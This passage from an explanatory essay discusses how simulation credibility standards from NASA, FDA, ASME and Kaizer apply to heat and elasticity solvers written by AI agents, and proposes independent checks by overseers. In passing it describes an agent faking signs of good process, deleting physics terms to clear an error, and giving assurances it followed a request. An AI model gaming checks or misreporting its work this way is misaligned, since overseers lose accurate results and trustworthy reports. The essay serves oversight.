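NASA also offers a matrix for deciding how strictly to apply the standard, which combines five levels of influence with five levels of consequence. If the simulation is the only evidence for the pump's power limit and a mistake could cause a severe injury, the result is red, which makes the project a clear candidate for all 43 requirements. With a few tests of the real pump in real conditions and many of similar pumps, the influence would drop to the middle level and the result to yellow. Managers and a technical authority would then decide which requirements to apply. If the simulation were used to choose prototypes and a mistake had negligible consequences, the result would be green.

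#### Grading the process or the result

The usual objection to maturity scores is that they measure the process, not the accuracy of the result. Oberkampf and colleagues agree, and say that users often misread a rising score as rising accuracy. In their example, a team analyses uncertainty for the first time and finds that variation in weld strength has a large effect. Its score for uncertainty analysis rises from 0 to 1, although its predictions are no more accurate than before.

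They reply that the decision-maker now knows about the welds, which is useful in itself. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call the method a communication tool that must come with a discussion of the evidence. NASA adds that nobody can assess credibility directly, only the factors that contribute to it. Some of NASA's levels do depend on results. According to Validas, level 4 for validation requires all of the model's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system.

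The reply is convincing as long as people read the evidence behind the scores. It is weaker for AI-written programs, because an agent can produce the signs of a good process in a few minutes. Setting up version control, writing routine tests and comparing results with a benchmark or two is most of what level 1 for code verification requires. The steady-rod program with a conductivity of 1.01 could easily reach that level, since its routine tests might only compare new output with old. Measuring the order of accuracy against the correct solution, as level 2 requires for some algorithms, would expose the mistake.

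### What the standards cover

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning. It therefore covers a conventional heat solver even if an AI agent wrote it, but not a neural network that a person trained to predict temperatures.

Most other work on AI concerns *learned models*, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written equations. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but ASME's March 2026 overview of its standards contains no document from that group. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who chairs the subcommittee, writes in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* that it has turned to developing a way to assess the credibility of learned models. The 16 recommendations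 by Jakeman and colleagues are also for learned models, and several, such as documenting how the developers chose the training settings, have no counterpart in a conventional solver. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard.

There seems to be no published standard specifically for conventional simulations written by AI. The existing checks still apply to such a program's equations, grid and expected order of accuracy, so the gap is limited to the factors that depend on who wrote the program.

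### Replacing a track record

NASA grades how well an organisation managed a model's development, and recommends recording the model's earlier uses. Its handbook also lists the qualifications of developers and analysts among the things to report. This information is useful for judging an engineering team's work, but a program that an AI agent has just written has no earlier uses, and the agent has no professional history to report.

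Oberkampf and colleagues value experienced scientists highly, but say that such people can't carry the whole weight of a large analysis when a mistake would have serious consequences. The same should apply to a language model. But each of these factors has a possible replacement:

- Instead of relying on software-quality procedures, the overseer can test the delivered program with a manufactured solution that the agent has never seen.
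- For a history of use, the overseer can have the agent write input for an established solver.
- In place of a developer's qualifications, the overseer can use the agent's measured success rate on similar problems with known answers.
- For technical review, the company can name a person who knows the device and is responsible for accepting the result. Another agent is a weaker substitute, because it may misread the request in the same way.

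NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, advises teams to rerun their code-verification tests after every major release of a solver, but not after minor updates to the operating system. If an AI wrote the solver, teams should rerun the tests after every edit.

Showing that an agent rarely fails takes more test problems than people might expect. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it solves n problems without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 perfect results would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. That could be enough for choosing prototypes, but not for setting a limit that protects patients from burns. The results may also no longer apply once the provider updates the language model.

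### Kaizer's complete set of errors

Kaizer criticises most existing frameworks for relying heavily on past experience and expert judgement, which may not help identify new kinds of error. This criticism seems especially relevant to AI-written simulations. Few human engineers would delete the stress terms from an elasticity model to clear an error message, so a checklist based on human mistakes might not cover it.

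Kaizer proposes starting from axioms, which are statements that must be true of any credible model. A reviewer then assesses whether each one can reasonably be demonstrated. He designed the framework for learned models but treats physics-based models as a special case in which people have knowledge beyond what is in the data. If that works, the framework could cover an AI-written solver without a separate standard.

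Kaizer's *Developing a Universal Error Assessment Framework for Modeling and Simulation* describes a related idea, the *complete set* of errors. A set is complete if knowing every error in it exactly would let someone correct the simulation to match the real system. For the leaky rod, the sixteen-cell program gave 412.85 seconds and the real rod took 420. Removing the grid error of 0.51 seconds gives 412.34, and adding 7.66 seconds for the missing leak gives 420. These two errors form a complete set if the measurement is exact.

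A list of errors can meet this definition without being useful. For example, the single error "the simulation is 7.15 seconds too low" is a complete set. A list helps a reviewer more if it divides the total error into parts that someone can estimate separately. Kaizer does this by comparing the real system, the conceptual model, the equations, the program and the data. He also ranks the ways of estimating each error by how trustworthy they are. For an AI-written program, an agent's assurance that it followed the request would presumably rank near the bottom, and an independent comparison of the program with the user's own words much higher.

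Kaizer reports that a framework for data-driven models has made the commission's reviews more consistent and complete, and much faster. But he acknowledges that measuring errors doesn't by itself show that a simulation is credible. He suggests basing the acceptable level for each error on past simulations that people judged credible. This reintroduces some of the reliance on experience that he criticises, and there are few well-documented AI-written simulations to learn from. For now, an overseer could use the levels from conventional simulations with a similar model risk, because a wrong power limit does the same harm whoever wrote the program.
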